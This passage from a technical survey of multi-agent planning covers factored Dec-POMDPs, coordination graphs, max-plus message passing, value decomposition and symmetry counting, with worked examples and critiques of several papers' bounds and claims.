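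The policy $\pi$ describes how the planner samples joint actions. The agents in $e'\cap e$ belong to both groups, and those in $e'\setminus e$ belong only to $e'$. The expert for $e$ thus adds the average value of every other group, given the actions of the agents in $e$.

A bias that is the same for all joint actions doesn't change their ranking. The bias is the same if the groups don't overlap and the planner samples each group's actions independently of the others'. The experts then identify the best joint action.

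Overlapping groups can lead to a wrong choice even if the true value is a sum over those groups. Suppose three agents stand in a line, and the middle one chooses between a safe plan and a risky one. The safe plan earns 8 with each neighbour, whatever the neighbour does. The risky plan earns 10 with each neighbour that joins in and 0 with each that doesn't. The best joint action is for the middle agent to choose the risky plan and both neighbours to join in, which earns 20 in total, compared with 16 for the safe plan.

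If the neighbours join in half of the simulations, the expert for one pair estimates the value of the risky plan as 10 from that pair plus an average of 5 from the other. It estimates the value of the safe plan as 8 + 8. The two experts' estimates sum to 30 for the risky plan and 32 for the safe one, so the planner chooses the safe one. A least-squares fit with the same two edges would be exact, and the planner would correctly choose the risky plan. It would also do so using the experts if the neighbours joined in more than 60% of the simulations.

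Amato and Oliehoek also bound the loss for overlapping groups. Suppose the sampling is independent in the same sense, and changing the actions of the shared agents never changes the term $Q_{e'}$ of an overlapping group by more than

$$\frac{\epsilon}{|E|\,|\mathcal N(e)|\,|A_{e'\setminus e}|\,\pi(a_{e'\setminus e})}.$$

The joint action that the experts favour is then within $\epsilon$ of the best. Here $|E|$ is the number of groups, $|\mathcal N(e)|$ is the number of groups that overlap with $e$, and $|A_{e'\setminus e}|$ is the number of joint actions of the agents in $e'$ but not in $e$. Under uniform sampling the last two factors cancel. For ten agents in a line, most pairs overlap with two others, so the limit is $\epsilon/18$. If a shared agent can change a neighbouring term by one point, the guarantee ensures only that the joint action is within 18 points of the best.

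These results concern a single decision and don't directly cover the full planner, because its exploration rule makes the groups' choices depend on one another. Amato and Oliehoek show that the value estimates may never converge in the version with factored trees. The value of a local history there depends on what the other agents have seen and will do, and both change as the search changes its policy.

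### Firefighters and sensor grids

In the experiments, the firefighters had ten steps, and a fire could break out at any house with a small probability. With four agents, ordinary POMCP did badly with few simulations but best with many. Factored trees gave good results after very few simulations but then stopped improving. Factored statistics also started well and came close to POMCP's results with many simulations.

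With ten agents, POMCP was only slightly better than random actions, and both factored versions did much better. Factored trees again needed few simulations, and factored statistics kept improving until they reached about the same level.

Factored trees did worse on a second problem, in which sensors along two edges of a grid track a moving target. Each sensor can use a strong or a weak scan, or save energy by doing nothing, and the team earns more if two sensors detect the target together. Each group contained all the sensors on one edge and a single sensor from the other. Both factored versions did much better than POMCP with the available simulations, but factored trees settled on a poor policy. Amato and Oliehoek explain that the local histories had lost information about the target's previous position. If a sensor outside the group had just detected the target, the group's tree had no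 record of it.

Other experiments tested teams of four agents that knew only roughly how accurate their sensors were and had to learn while acting. On the firefighting problem, both factored versions approached the value that POMCP reached with the true model and 100,000 simulations per step. Factored trees learned fastest, and over 50 steps they also did better than factored statistics. Over ten steps, factored statistics did better than factored trees once there were enough simulations, because factored statistics use the full history.

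### Choosing joint actions by passing messages

Variable elimination can take too much time and memory if the coordination graph has many edges. Max-plus, which Oliehoek and colleagues used to solve Bayesian games, replaces it with messages between neighbours. For groups of two, agent $i$ sends agent $j$ one number for each of $j$'s actions:

$$m_{i\to j}(a_j)=\max_{a_i}\Big[\sum_{k\neq j}m_{k\to i}(a_i)+Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\Big]$$

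The sum runs over $i$'s neighbours other than $j$, so that $i$ doesn't send $j$'s information back to it. The message gives the best total that $i$'s side of the graph can contribute for each action of $j$. After several rounds, each agent chooses the action with the largest sum of incoming messages. In the example with the safe and risky plans, each neighbour would send the middle agent 10 for the risky plan and 8 for the safe one, and the middle agent would correctly choose the risky plan.

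On a graph without cycles, the messages stop changing after finitely many rounds and give the exact maximum. The final message from an agent at the end of a line is the same table that variable elimination would create. The best joint action must also be unique to guarantee that the agents select it when each chooses separately. If two agents have to match colours and all colours are equally good, their messages are tied, and they may choose different colours.

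On a graph with cycles, an agent's information can travel around a cycle and come back as if it were new. The messages may then grow without limit or never settle, and the final choice may not be optimal. Implementations subtract the average from each message to stop the growth, mix new messages with old ones, or keep the best joint action found so far, which also lets the planner stop at any time with an answer.

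Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, combined max-plus with factored tree search for teams that see the full state. With 32 computers connected in a ring, choosing an action took about 16 seconds with max-plus and 35 with variable elimination, and the rewards were similar. They also simulated delivery drones that must avoid one another on the way to their goals. The graph changed at every step because only drones that were close together or had the same goal needed an edge. With eight drones, max-plus took about one second per action, while variable elimination took 40. Max-plus also handled 48 drones, but variable elimination ran out of memory on the larger problems.

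If the agents add an exploration bonus to every message, it accumulates around each cycle, so Choudhury and colleagues added it to the messages only after the last round or to the agents' final choices. In tests with four computers, adding it to the final choices was enough.

### From ten firefighters to 64

Tracking the belief remains hard even when the planner can choose a joint action quickly. With 64 firefighters there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible joint observations. POMCP keeps a particle only if its simulated joint observation exactly matches the real one, which almost never happens in a team this large.

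Galesloot, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs*, instead weight each particle in proportion to the probability of the real observation. With many agents, these weights can still become very uneven, because each is a product of one observation probability per agent. For planners with factored trees, they therefore keep a separate filter for each edge, which weights complete states by the observations of its two agents only. This assumes that the agents' observation errors are independent given the state and the joint action, but it does not require the state itself to factor. To start a simulation, the planner picks one of the filters, favouring those whose particles make the two agents' observations more probable, and draws a state from it.

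The resulting belief is biased because each filter uses only a small part of the evidence. Suppose house 1 is equally likely to be safe or at fire level 2, and agent 1 then sees flames there. With the sensors described earlier, the correct probability of a fire is 0.8. In a line of ten agents, only one of the nine filters uses agent 1's observation. If the planner draws from all nine equally often and no other agent has evidence about house 1, fire appears there in only 53% of the simulations. Adding particles makes each filter more accurate but doesn't remove this bias.

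Galesloot and colleagues also factored a different kind of tree search, Sparse-PFT. Its nodes are small sets of weighted particles, and each action leads to a limited number of child nodes, so the branching doesn't depend on the number of joint observations.

Galesloot and colleagues tested nine planners, with a limit of five seconds per step for the firefighting problem. The factored planners handled 64 agents, whereas Amato and Oliehoek had stopped at ten. The unfactored planners could not run with more than 20. On a problem where robots collect rocks of unknown quality, the largest team grew from two robots to six. The older factored-tree planner was also competitive on the problem with 64 firefighters, so the new belief methods explain only part of the progress. Galesloot and colleagues had to choose some details of that planner's particle filter themselves because the original description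 did not specify them.

With few agents, planning on the full joint value generally gave equal or better results. It has no approximation error from the graph, and the number of joint actions is still manageable.

The rock-collecting robots move around, so no fixed sparse graph describes their interactions. The experimenters nevertheless imposed one, connecting the robots in a line if their number was odd and in separate pairs if it was even. With many robots, these arbitrary graphs still gave better results than unfactored planning, because a biased estimate from many simulations can be more useful than an unbiased one from almost none. The choice of graph still affected the results, which rose and fell as the team size alternated between odd and even.

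The method for choosing the joint action also affected the results. Variable elimination did better with the robots, but max-plus earned much higher rewards in the firefighting problem. This is surprising because the firefighters' graph is a line, where both methods should find the same maximum. The difference may come from running time or from how the two methods break ties.

### A bound on the error of the sum

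Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error of a learned sum. Their method learns a value function for each pair of agents, as if the pair could always choose its own future actions, and combines these functions with max-plus. Let $\hat Q$ be the learned sum and $Q^*$ the true optimal value. The bound is

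$$\|\hat Q-Q^*\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{MS}}}{1-\gamma}+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\Big)+\epsilon_{\mathrm{NN}}.$$

The left side is the largest error over all states and joint actions. On the right, $\beta$ is the error from splitting the value into groups, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{MS}}$ is the error from inexact message passing, $M$ is the amount of data, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{NN}}$ is the neural network's error.

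Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that $\beta$ is zero if the groups don't overlap. The proof assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, that rewards are a sum over groups, and that each group observes its own state exactly. Under these assumptions, non-overlapping groups are separate problems, so the result is the earlier theorem about complete separation applied to groups instead of single agents.

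The claim fails without these assumptions. Dividing four firefighters into two pairs doesn't make the error zero, because fires spread from one pair's houses to the other's. Correlated hidden states can also cause error, even if nothing spreads. In the example of two rooms whose tigers are always on the same side, a growl in one room is evidence about the other, so a team that shares its observations can earn more reward than the sum of the separate values.

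Overlapping groups cause an error even when all the assumptions hold. Suppose the middle agent of three can help one neighbour at each step, which earns 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true joint value is 10. But each pair's value function is computed as if the middle agent will always help that pair from the next step on. The pair that gets help now has a value of 10 and the other has a value of 9, so the sum is 19.

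Let $g$ be the largest difference between the sum of the groups' separate maxima and the maximum of their sum. With exact learning, the sum of the group values is wrong by at most $\gamma g/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, $g=20-19=1$, and this bound equals the actual error of 9.

The published bound is harder to use because the paper defines $\beta$ in two ways. One definition is $\gamma g/(1-\gamma)$, which the theorem divides by $1-\gamma$ again, giving 90 in the example. The theorem's proof uses another, which makes $\beta$ zero for any groups with additive rewards, even overlapping ones. Message passing is exact on a line, so with this second definition the bound would wrongly be zero in the example.

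In experiments, teams of three to ten simulated agents had to cover landmarks without colliding. The method learns separate values for coverage and collisions, so a user can change the balance between them without retraining. It gave better trade-offs than five other methods, although one matched its coverage at some settings with ten agents. For teams of three or more, the coverage rewards are not a sum over pairs, as stated in an appendix to the paper. The appendix assigns this discrepancy to $\beta$, but neither definition of $\beta$ measures it.

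### One term per agent, fitted during the search

A planner can also use one term per agent and try to limit the resulting error. *MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) presents a tree search that assigns an unknown number to each action of each agent and treats the return of a joint action as the sum of the numbers for the chosen actions. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions but only 80 such numbers. The planner estimates these numbers from simulated returns and adds a bonus for joint actions whose returns are still uncertain.

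If the returns are such a sum plus noise, the total reward lost through exploration over $T$ trials grows in proportion to $nd\sqrt{T}\ln T$, for $n$ agents with $d$ actions each. The guarantee doesn't cover returns like those in the payoff matrix.

For such cases, Tang and colleagues weight the errors unequally. They penalize underestimates more than overestimates for good joint actions, and do the reverse for poor ones. In the payoff matrix, for example, if errors in the top-left cell count 1.5 times as much as errors in the other cells, the best-fitting sum favours A for both agents. It estimates that cell at −3.1, far from the true value of 8, but this is now the highest estimate in the table. The planner still has to try the good joint action before it can give that action more weight.

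In matrix games with eight agents, ten actions and non-additive payoffs, MALinZero scored 693 after 2,000 steps, compared with 672 for the next best method, the tree search MAZero. With two agents, the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. On three maps of a StarCraft combat benchmark, MALinZero won more than 95% of its battles and needed 50% to 70% fewer training steps than MAZero to reach the same win rate. Each StarCraft result comes from only three runs.

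### Letting each agent choose alone

Methods that learn value functions for separated agents usually need individual terms, because the agents can't pass messages before they act. Each agent $i$ learns a function $Q_i(\theta_i,a_i)$ of its own history and picks the action with the highest value. For this to produce the best joint action, the individual choices must agree with the joint one:

$$\arg\max_a Q(\theta,a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(\theta_1,a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(\theta_n,a_n)\Big)$$

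Value-decomposition networks (VDN) ensure this by making the joint value a sum of the agents' individual values. QMIX allows any function of these values that never decreases when one of them rises. During training, a neural network learns this function and can use the full state, which the agents don't need when they act.

Neither method can represent the payoff matrix. Agent 1 should prefer A if agent 2 chooses A, and B or C otherwise, but in both methods an agent's ranking of its own actions can't reverse when another agent changes its action. Weighted QMIX gives more weight to errors on the best joint actions, much as MALinZero does. QTRAN drops QMIX's restriction but is more complicated to train. It can represent the matrix, which satisfies the general condition as long as both agents give A their highest individual value.

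Even the general condition excludes some problems. In the two-agent tiger problem with shared observations, whether an agent should open a door after one growl depends on what the other agent heard, and no function of the first agent's own history can reflect that. A coordination graph can represent this value with an edge between the agents, but only if the edge's local term uses both histories, so the agents would have to communicate before they act.

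## Planning for hundreds of agents and bounding what is lost

The online planners that coordinate 64 firefighters need shared observations, and exact solvers for general Dec-POMDPs handle only very small teams. In *Approximate Solutions for Factored Dec-POMDPs with Many Agents*, Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2013) computed policies for up to 1,000 firefighters, each acting on its own observations. Earlier planners for general factored Dec-POMDPs had handled at most 20 agents. Their method does not guarantee the quality of its policies, and no efficient planner can do so for every problem.

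### Sweeping forward without looking back

Their method builds on forward-sweep policy computation, which treats each step as a Bayesian game like the one for the last step of the firefighting problem. The planner solves the game for the first step and fixes the resulting decision rules. It then works out how likely each private history is under those rules and moves on to the second step. At step $t$ it chooses

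$$\delta_t=\arg\max_{\delta}\sum_e\sum_{\theta_e}\Pr(\theta_e\mid b^0,\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{t-1})\;Q_e\big(\theta_e,\delta_e(\theta_e)\big),$$

where $Q_e$ estimates the reward that group $e$ will contribute from this step onwards.

The sweep would be exact if these payoffs came from an optimal joint policy. The planner doesn't have one, so it uses estimates and therefore can't guarantee an optimal plan. Unlike multi-agent A*, it never revisits a rule, so an error at the first step stays in the plan.

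Three further obstacles stand between this scheme and a street with hundreds of houses, and each calls for its own approximation.

The group of agents involved in an exact term can grow large. In a six-step problem, the term for a house in the middle of a long street involves 12 agents at the first step. The planner instead uses groups that the designer fixes in advance, here each pair of neighbours at every step. This assumes that an agent's effect on a house fades with distance. In tests with five agents, wider groups often gave the same value, but sometimes did slightly better or slightly worse, which is possible because the payoffs are only estimates.

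**Transfer planning takes its payoffs from a smaller task.** For every pair of neighbouring agents, the planner uses the values of a street with two agents and three houses, which has 27 states. It solves this task once and reuses the result along the whole street. A common alternative is to use the value of the full problem with a visible state, but a street of 1,001 houses has $3^{1001}$ states, too many to enumerate. That value also stops being a sum of small terms after one step back in time, because the best joint action depends on the whole street.

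The borrowed values leave out the fires and firefighters beyond the three houses. They also overlap, since most houses belong to three pairs' tasks and are counted three times in the sum. The sum therefore doesn't estimate or bound the team's reward, but it only has to rank the decision rules well.

The planner needs the joint probability of the fire levels and histories in each group, which is intractable to compute exactly. It approximates this probability by storing a separate distribution for each house and each agent's history, much as Boyen and Koller do with clusters of state variables. If it only multiplied these distributions together, an agent's history would give no evidence about the fires, and a payoff that depends only on the fires would be the same whatever the agent had seen. The planner therefore keeps the link between an agent's latest observation and the fire levels that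 produced it. With up to six agents, exact probabilities rarely gave better plans, and computing them took exponentially more time.

Max-plus then solves each game approximately, choosing an action for every history of every agent.

### A thousand firefighters

Oliehoek and colleagues first tested the planner on problems small enough to solve exactly, with two firefighters and up to six steps or three firefighters and up to four steps. It found plans of optimal value when the borrowed payoffs were computed as if agents learned one another's observations one step late. When the payoffs were computed as if agents could see the state, the plans were nearly optimal.

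The second test problem, Aloha, has a row of islands that must send radio messages to their own inhabitants, and messages collide if two neighbouring islands transmit at once. Some reward terms involve three islands. The planner matched the optimum wherever the experimenters could compute it. But each island receives one of three observations per step, so at the fourth step it has 27 possible histories. A group of three islands then has 19,683 combinations of histories, and the planner ran out of memory.

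In five-step firefighting problems with up to ten agents, the planner did at least as well as the competing methods in almost every case. A direct search through policies, one of the competitors, ran out of memory with more than five agents. Another version of the planner used regression to fit its payoffs to the values of the full problem. That version could not scale, and although it did slightly better with five and six agents, it did very badly with four, where the regression equations were nearly degenerate.

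For larger teams, the experimenters used the payoffs that assume the state is visible. The table shows the largest team for each horizon. The last column counts the combinations of two neighbours' histories at the last step, summed over all neighbouring pairs.

| Steps | Firefighters | Histories per agent at the last step | Local combinations of histories |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 3,996 |
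| 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 15,984 |
| 4 | 750 | 8 | 47,936 |
| 5 | 300 | 16 | 76,544 |
| 6 | 100 | 32 | 101,376 |

Running time grew in proportion to the number of agents, and the method ran out of memory before reaching the one-hour time limit. The number of histories still doubles with every step, so the method scales much better with the number of agents than with the horizon.

### Judging a plan when nobody knows the best one

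At this size the only baseline left was a random policy. Even finding the best plan in which each agent always repeats one action would mean searching $2^{1000}$ combinations. Beating a random policy by a wide margin gives little indication of how close a plan is to optimal.

Oliehoek and colleagues expect their plans to be close to optimal, but their evidence is indirect. Their six-step plans earned about as much as their five-step plans, so almost all the fires must be out by the sixth step. A better plan might still put them out sooner and lose less on the way.

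An upper bound on the best achievable value is more informative. The planner can estimate the value of its own plan from simulations, and the optimum must lie between that value and the bound. Koops and colleagues compute a bound by revealing the state at intervals. This limits the number of beliefs the calculation can reach, so the bound suits long horizons. But it treats the state as a whole, so it cannot be used for a street of hundreds of houses.

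In their 2015 paper on influence-optimistic values, Oliehoek and colleagues bound the value of such a street by dividing it into parts. Each part has a few agents and houses, and every reward term belongs to exactly one part. The outside world still affects a part through its influence sources, such as the fire level next door and the action of the nearest outside agent. Instead of using the exact influence, the bound assumes the most favourable values of these sources. In its simplest form, with a visible local state, it computes

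$$Q_c^t(x_c,a_c)=\max_{u}\sum_{x_c'}\Pr(x_c'\mid x_c,a_c,u)\Big[R_c(x_c,a_c,x_c')+\max_{a_c'}Q_c^{t+1}(x_c',a_c')\Big],$$

where $u$ stands for the influence sources of part $c$. The history that predicts the sources drops out of the problem, and so does the work of computing the influence.

### Why the sum is an upper bound

Let $V_c(\pi)$ be the expected reward from part $c$ under joint policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ an optimal joint policy, and $\hat V_c$ the optimistic value of the part. Then

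$$V(\pi^*)=\sum_c V_c(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_c\max_{\pi}V_c(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_c\hat V_c.$$

The equality holds because every reward term belongs to one part. The first inequality holds because a team devoted entirely to one part would earn at least as much reward from it as under $\pi^*$, which may give up reward there for the sake of the other parts. The second inequality follows by working backwards from the last step. Under any real policy, the value of a local state and action is an average over the sources, and an average cannot exceed their maximum.

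The bound overshoots in a one-step example with three firefighters and four houses, each known to be at fire level 1. A house with one firefighter ends at an expected level of 0.4, since its neighbours are burning, and a house with none ends at 1.8. The best plan sends one firefighter to each of three houses, for a value of $-(3\times0.4+1.8)=-3.0$.

If we divide the street in the middle, agent 1 serves houses 1 and 2, agent 3 serves houses 3 and 4, and agent 2 lies outside both parts. For the left half, we assume that agent 2 comes to house 2 and send agent 1 to house 1, which gives a value of −0.8. For the right half, we assume that agent 2 comes to house 3, which also gives −0.8. The bound is the sum, −1.6, which is too high by 1.4 because we assumed agent 2 could be in two places at once.

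The choice of parts affects how tight the bound is. If the division falls between houses 3 and 4, the first three houses have a value of −1.2. House 4 is alone, so we can assume agent 3 comes and house 3 is not burning, which puts out the fire at house 4 for certain. The bound is then −1.2, further from the true value than before.

Oliehoek and colleagues give three versions of the local calculation. The loosest lets the agents see the local state, the next lets them share observations within the part, and the tightest keeps their observations private. Optimism multiplies the computation in each backward step by the number of values the sources can take. For a part with five agents and four steps, the loosest version took 3.3 seconds and the tightest took 45 minutes. The street, however long, needs only two kinds of calculation, one for parts at the ends and one for parts in the middle.

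### How tight the bounds are

In four-step firefighting problems with up to 700 agents, transfer-planning policies typically lost 1.4 to 1.7 times as much to fire as the lower limit implied by the bound. This ratio stayed roughly constant as the street grew. No plan can lose less than the lower limit, so the policies typically lose at most about 70% more than the best possible plan. Previously, the only available bound for such problems was zero, the value if no fire ever burned.

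The bounds for three-step Aloha problems were much tighter.

| Islands | Value of the plan | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | −71.99 | −72.00 | 1.00 |
| 75 | −111.07 | −107.06 | 1.04 |
| 100 | −148.70 | −144.00 | 1.03 |
| 250 | −382.47 | −360.00 | 1.06 |

With 50 islands, the plan's value appears to be 0.01 better than the bound allows. This difference is sampling error, because the value is estimated from 10,000 simulations.

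The bound is loose when the outside world can make a large difference to a part. In the firefighting problem, two agents at one house put out its fire completely, so an imaginary helper is very valuable. Optimistically assuming such help at one end of a street more than halves the losses compared with the same street on its own. When the experimenters reduced the probability that two agents extinguish a fire, the bound came closer to the true value. Larger parts also tightened the bound, since the helpers at the edges then account for a smaller share of the reward. But the planner must solve each part optimally, which limits their size.

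Optimistic values can also speed up an exact search over influences. In one five-step House Search problem with poor sensors, values that accounted for sensor noise reduced the search from 148 nodes to 23 and the time from 31 minutes to about four. In another problem, these values removed some nodes but took so long to compute that the search was slower overall.

### Separating the price of privacy from planning errors

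A team of separated agents may do worse than a central controller for two reasons. Let $V_{\text{shared}}$ be the best value with shared observations, $V_{\text{private}}$ the best value without them, and $V(\pi)$ the value of the plan that the planner found. Then

$$V_{\text{shared}}-V(\pi)=\big[V_{\text{shared}}-V_{\text{private}}\big]+\big[V_{\text{private}}-V(\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is the value lost because information is private, which no planner can reduce. The second contains every loss from approximation, including those from splitting the value into local terms. In the two-step tiger problem, the whole difference between 10.8 and −4 falls in the first bracket, because −4 is the optimal value for separated agents. In large problems the two losses are hard to measure separately, since $V_{\text{private}}$ is unknown.

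Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the total loss on a problem small enough for a near-optimal central plan. Four machine components wear out, and each has its own agent that can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Inspections are noisy. The system fails when any component fails in the series version, and only when all four fail in the parallel version. The central plan comes from SARSOP, a POMDP solver that computes a plan and bounds on the optimal cost.

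The average extra cost of seven learning methods, each represented by its best training run, was 0.3% in the series system and 10.3% in the parallel one. One of the seven, DCMAC, gives every agent all the information, so the average does not measure the effect of private information alone. The individual results in the table below are more useful. Their percentages are calculated from the costs that Bhustali and colleagues report. The table also includes DDQN, a fully central learner that is not in the average.

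| Method | What each agent knows when acting | How the method learns | Extra cost, series | Extra cost, parallel |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| DDQN | everything | one value per joint action | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| DCMAC | everything | separate action choices | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| IACC-PS | its own component | separate action choices, central value estimate | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| QMIX-PS | its own component | monotonic combination of individual values | 0.0% | 12.5% |
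| VDN-PS | its own component | sum of individual values | −0.1% | 15.4% |

DCMAC's 6.8% loss must come from learning. Its agents share everything, so private information cannot explain the loss. Because they all know the same history, each can in principle carry out its own part of the best joint action, even though they choose actions separately. DCMAC's best policy maintained only component 2, while the central plan maintained components 1 and 2. Four of the ten runs of another fully central learner ended with almost the same cost as DCMAC.

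The result for IACC-PS limits the first bracket. Its best policy costs 6.3% more than SARSOP's plan for a controller that sees every inspection result, and the best possible policy for separated agents can cost no more than the IACC-PS policy. The IACC-PS policy is a fixed timetable that uses no observations. Agents 1 and 2 each repair their component every five steps, at staggered times, and no agent inspects anything.

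This limit is relative to SARSOP's plan, which may not be optimal. When the solver stopped after 48 hours, its parallel plan had a cost of 50.41, and its approximate lower bound was 43.67. If the optimum were as low as that bound, the timetable's cost would be 23% above it.

VDN-PS and QMIX-PS use the same private information as IACC-PS but lose about twice as much. Their restricted value functions are a likely reason, although the methods differ in other ways. A one-step game in the paper isolates the effect. Two components have failed, and both agents know it. Suppose repairs cost 50 and 30 and a system failure costs 240.

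| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent 1 does nothing | −240 | −30 |
| Agent 1 repairs | −50 | −80 |

These are the payoffs for the parallel system, where one repair is enough. The team does best when only agent 2 repairs. But a sum of individual values, fitted equally to all four cells, gives repairing a value 70 points higher than doing nothing for agent 1 and 90 points higher for agent 2. Both agents therefore repair, and the team loses 50 points. This loss comes from factorisation alone, since no private information is involved. In the series system both repairs are necessary, so both agents are right to prefer repairing.

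Bhustali and colleagues also state that QMIX cannot represent the best joint action in the parallel game. Their proof shows only that QMIX cannot reproduce the whole payoff table, as with the earlier matrix. QMIX can still select the best joint action by assigning the higher value to doing nothing for agent 1 and to repairing for agent 2.

### Agents that can swap places

Transfer planning and the optimistic bounds save work by solving one small task and reusing the solution along the street. They exploit both repetition and weak dependence, while another line of research relies on repetition alone.

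Independence means that some agents do not affect some parts of the problem. Symmetry means that two agents can swap roles without changing anything. Neither implies the other. If twelve identical firefighters can each drive to any house, every one of them can affect every fire, so the interaction graph shows no independence to exploit. The firefighters are still symmetric, because the outcome depends only on how many go to each house. By contrast, agents 1 and 9 in the street example have little effect on each other, but they cannot swap roles because they serve different houses.

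*Lifting DecPOMDPs for Nanoscale Systems* (2021) proposed using this symmetry for systems of very many tiny devices. The planner divides the agents into groups whose members have the same actions and observations. Swapping two members' actions must not change the transitions or rewards, and swapping their observations must not change the observation probabilities. The planner can then replace the list of who chose what with a histogram of how many members chose each action. For a group of 12 agents with two actions, 13 histograms replace 4,096 joint actions. The histogram in which 8 agents choose action A and 4 choose B, for example, covers 495 of them.

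### Why counting observations backfires

The smaller model does not necessarily have fewer policies. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) traces the problem to policies that use the histograms themselves as actions and observations. Such a policy is defined for the group as a whole and prescribes an action histogram for every possible sequence of observation histograms.

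With 12 agents, two actions and two observations per agent, and two steps, the group has 13 possible action histograms and 13 possible observation histograms. Its policy makes one choice at the first step and 13 at the second, so there are $13^{14}$, or about $4\times10^{15}$, group policies. Without counting, each agent has $2^3=8$ policies, and the team has $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, joint policies. Counting makes this search far larger because the number of agents appears both in the base, through the action histograms, and in the exponent, through the observation histograms. Separated agents also could not follow a group policy directly, since none of them knows how many others made each observation.

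Karabulut and Braun keep the histograms in the transition, observation and reward tables but give each agent an ordinary policy based on its own history. They then count how many agents follow each policy. With $N$ agents and $J$ policies, the number of histograms is

$$\binom{N+J-1}{J-1}.$$

For 12 agents and 8 policies, this is 50,388 instead of 69 billion assignments of policies to agents. For 100 agents, it is about 26 billion instead of $2\times10^{90}$.

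The reduction is lossless because any two assignments with the same histogram differ only in which agent follows which policy, and by symmetry they have the same value. The method still allows agents to behave differently. For example, if the two failed components in the parallel system had equal repair costs, the best histogram would have one agent repairing and one doing nothing.

Karabulut and Braun prove that the counted problem has the same optimal value as the original. They also prove that, for a fixed horizon and fixed numbers of groups, actions and observations, the size of the model, the number of joint policies and the computation needed to evaluate one grow polynomially with the number of agents. They adapt dynamic programming to the counted form by building one set of policies per group and discarding any policy that never does better than the alternatives, whatever the state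 and the histogram of the other agents' policies. This produces the same result as ordinary dynamic programming, in time polynomial in the number of agents.

The exponent of that polynomial depends on the number of policies, which grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, so it can be enormous. Adding a third step gives each of the 12 agents 128 policies and raises the number of histograms from 50,388 to about $7\times10^{16}$. Each histogram combines at most $N!$ assignments, or about 479 million for 12 agents, so counting cannot offset the growth from a longer horizon.

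Small teams gain little from counting. In the two-step tiger problem, counting policies reduces 729 joint policies to 378 histograms, while counting actions and observations would give 1,296 group policies. Karabulut and Braun conclude from this example that the method helps only when the agents greatly outnumber the choices available to them.

The paper contains no experiments, so the team sizes and horizons the algorithm can handle in practice are unknown. It also does not address agents that are only roughly alike. The four components in the maintenance study have different repair costs, so each would need its own group, and counting would save nothing. A planner could treat similar components as identical, but would then need a separate bound on the value lost.

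## Ignoring distant parts of a network

Transfer planning assumes that an agent's effect on a house fades with distance. This has been proved for some networks, and a planner can use the result to work out how much of the network it can leave out. The proof requires either discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, or neighbours that affect one another only weakly.

### How far a change can travel

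*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks in which every agent has its own state. An agent's next state depends on its action, its current state and its neighbours' current states, while its reward depends only on its own state and action. In an epidemic, for example, a town can catch a disease only from neighbouring towns, and it can pay for measures that lower its risk. Each agent sees its own state exactly and chooses its action using only that state.

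For a fixed joint policy, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s rewards when the network starts in state $s$ with joint action $a$. Exponential decay holds with constants $c$ and $\rho<1$ if, for every agent $i$, every radius $\kappa$ and every joint policy of this kind, changing the states and actions of all agents more than $\kappa$ links away from agent $i$ changes $Q_i$ by at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$.

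With a discount factor $\gamma<1$, the property always holds. Suppose two starting situations differ only in parts of the network more than $\kappa$ links away from agent $i$. The difference comes closer by at most one link per step, just as the scopes of exact value terms grow by one neighbour per step. Agent $i$'s rewards at steps 0 to $\kappa$ therefore have the same distribution in both situations. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, each later reward can differ by at most $\bar r$, so the total difference is at most

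$$\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

The table shows the radius that keeps this bound below 0.1 when rewards go up to 1, and the number of agents within that radius on a long line and on a large square grid.

| Discount factor | Radius in links | Agents on a line | Agents on a grid |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 3,785 |
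| 0.99 | 687 | 1,375 | 945,313 |

With a discount factor of 0.9 or more, the radius may cover the whole network, in which case ignoring distant parts saves nothing. The radius grows partly because the same absolute error is applied to larger totals. An error of 0.1 is 5% of the largest possible total at a discount factor of 0.5, but 1% at 0.9. If 5% is acceptable in both cases, the radius at 0.9 falls to 28 links.

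*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) extends the result to agents that also use their neighbours' states. If they see those states without delay, a change can spread one extra link through an agent's action, so the radius should be one link longer.

### Learning with truncated values

A truncated value function keeps only the states and actions within $\kappa$ links of an agent and fills in the rest with arbitrary fixed values. Exponential decay guarantees that the error is at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$. The table of truncated values can still be very large. If each agent has two states and two actions and $\kappa = 4$, the table has 262,144 entries on a line but about $5\times10^{24}$ on a grid.

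Qu and colleagues use truncated values in a learning algorithm. Each agent follows its current policy for a while and estimates its own truncated values from experience. It then adjusts its policy in the direction that most increases the total value of the agents within $\kappa$ links. It can leave out agents further away because their truncated values don't depend on its action. Agents must exchange information within this radius while they learn, but not when they later carry out their policies.

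The algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policies have almost no effect on the total reward. This need not be the best joint policy, even among those that use only local states. The guarantee also has large constants. The bound on the average squared gradient, which measures how far the policies are from a stationary point, includes the term

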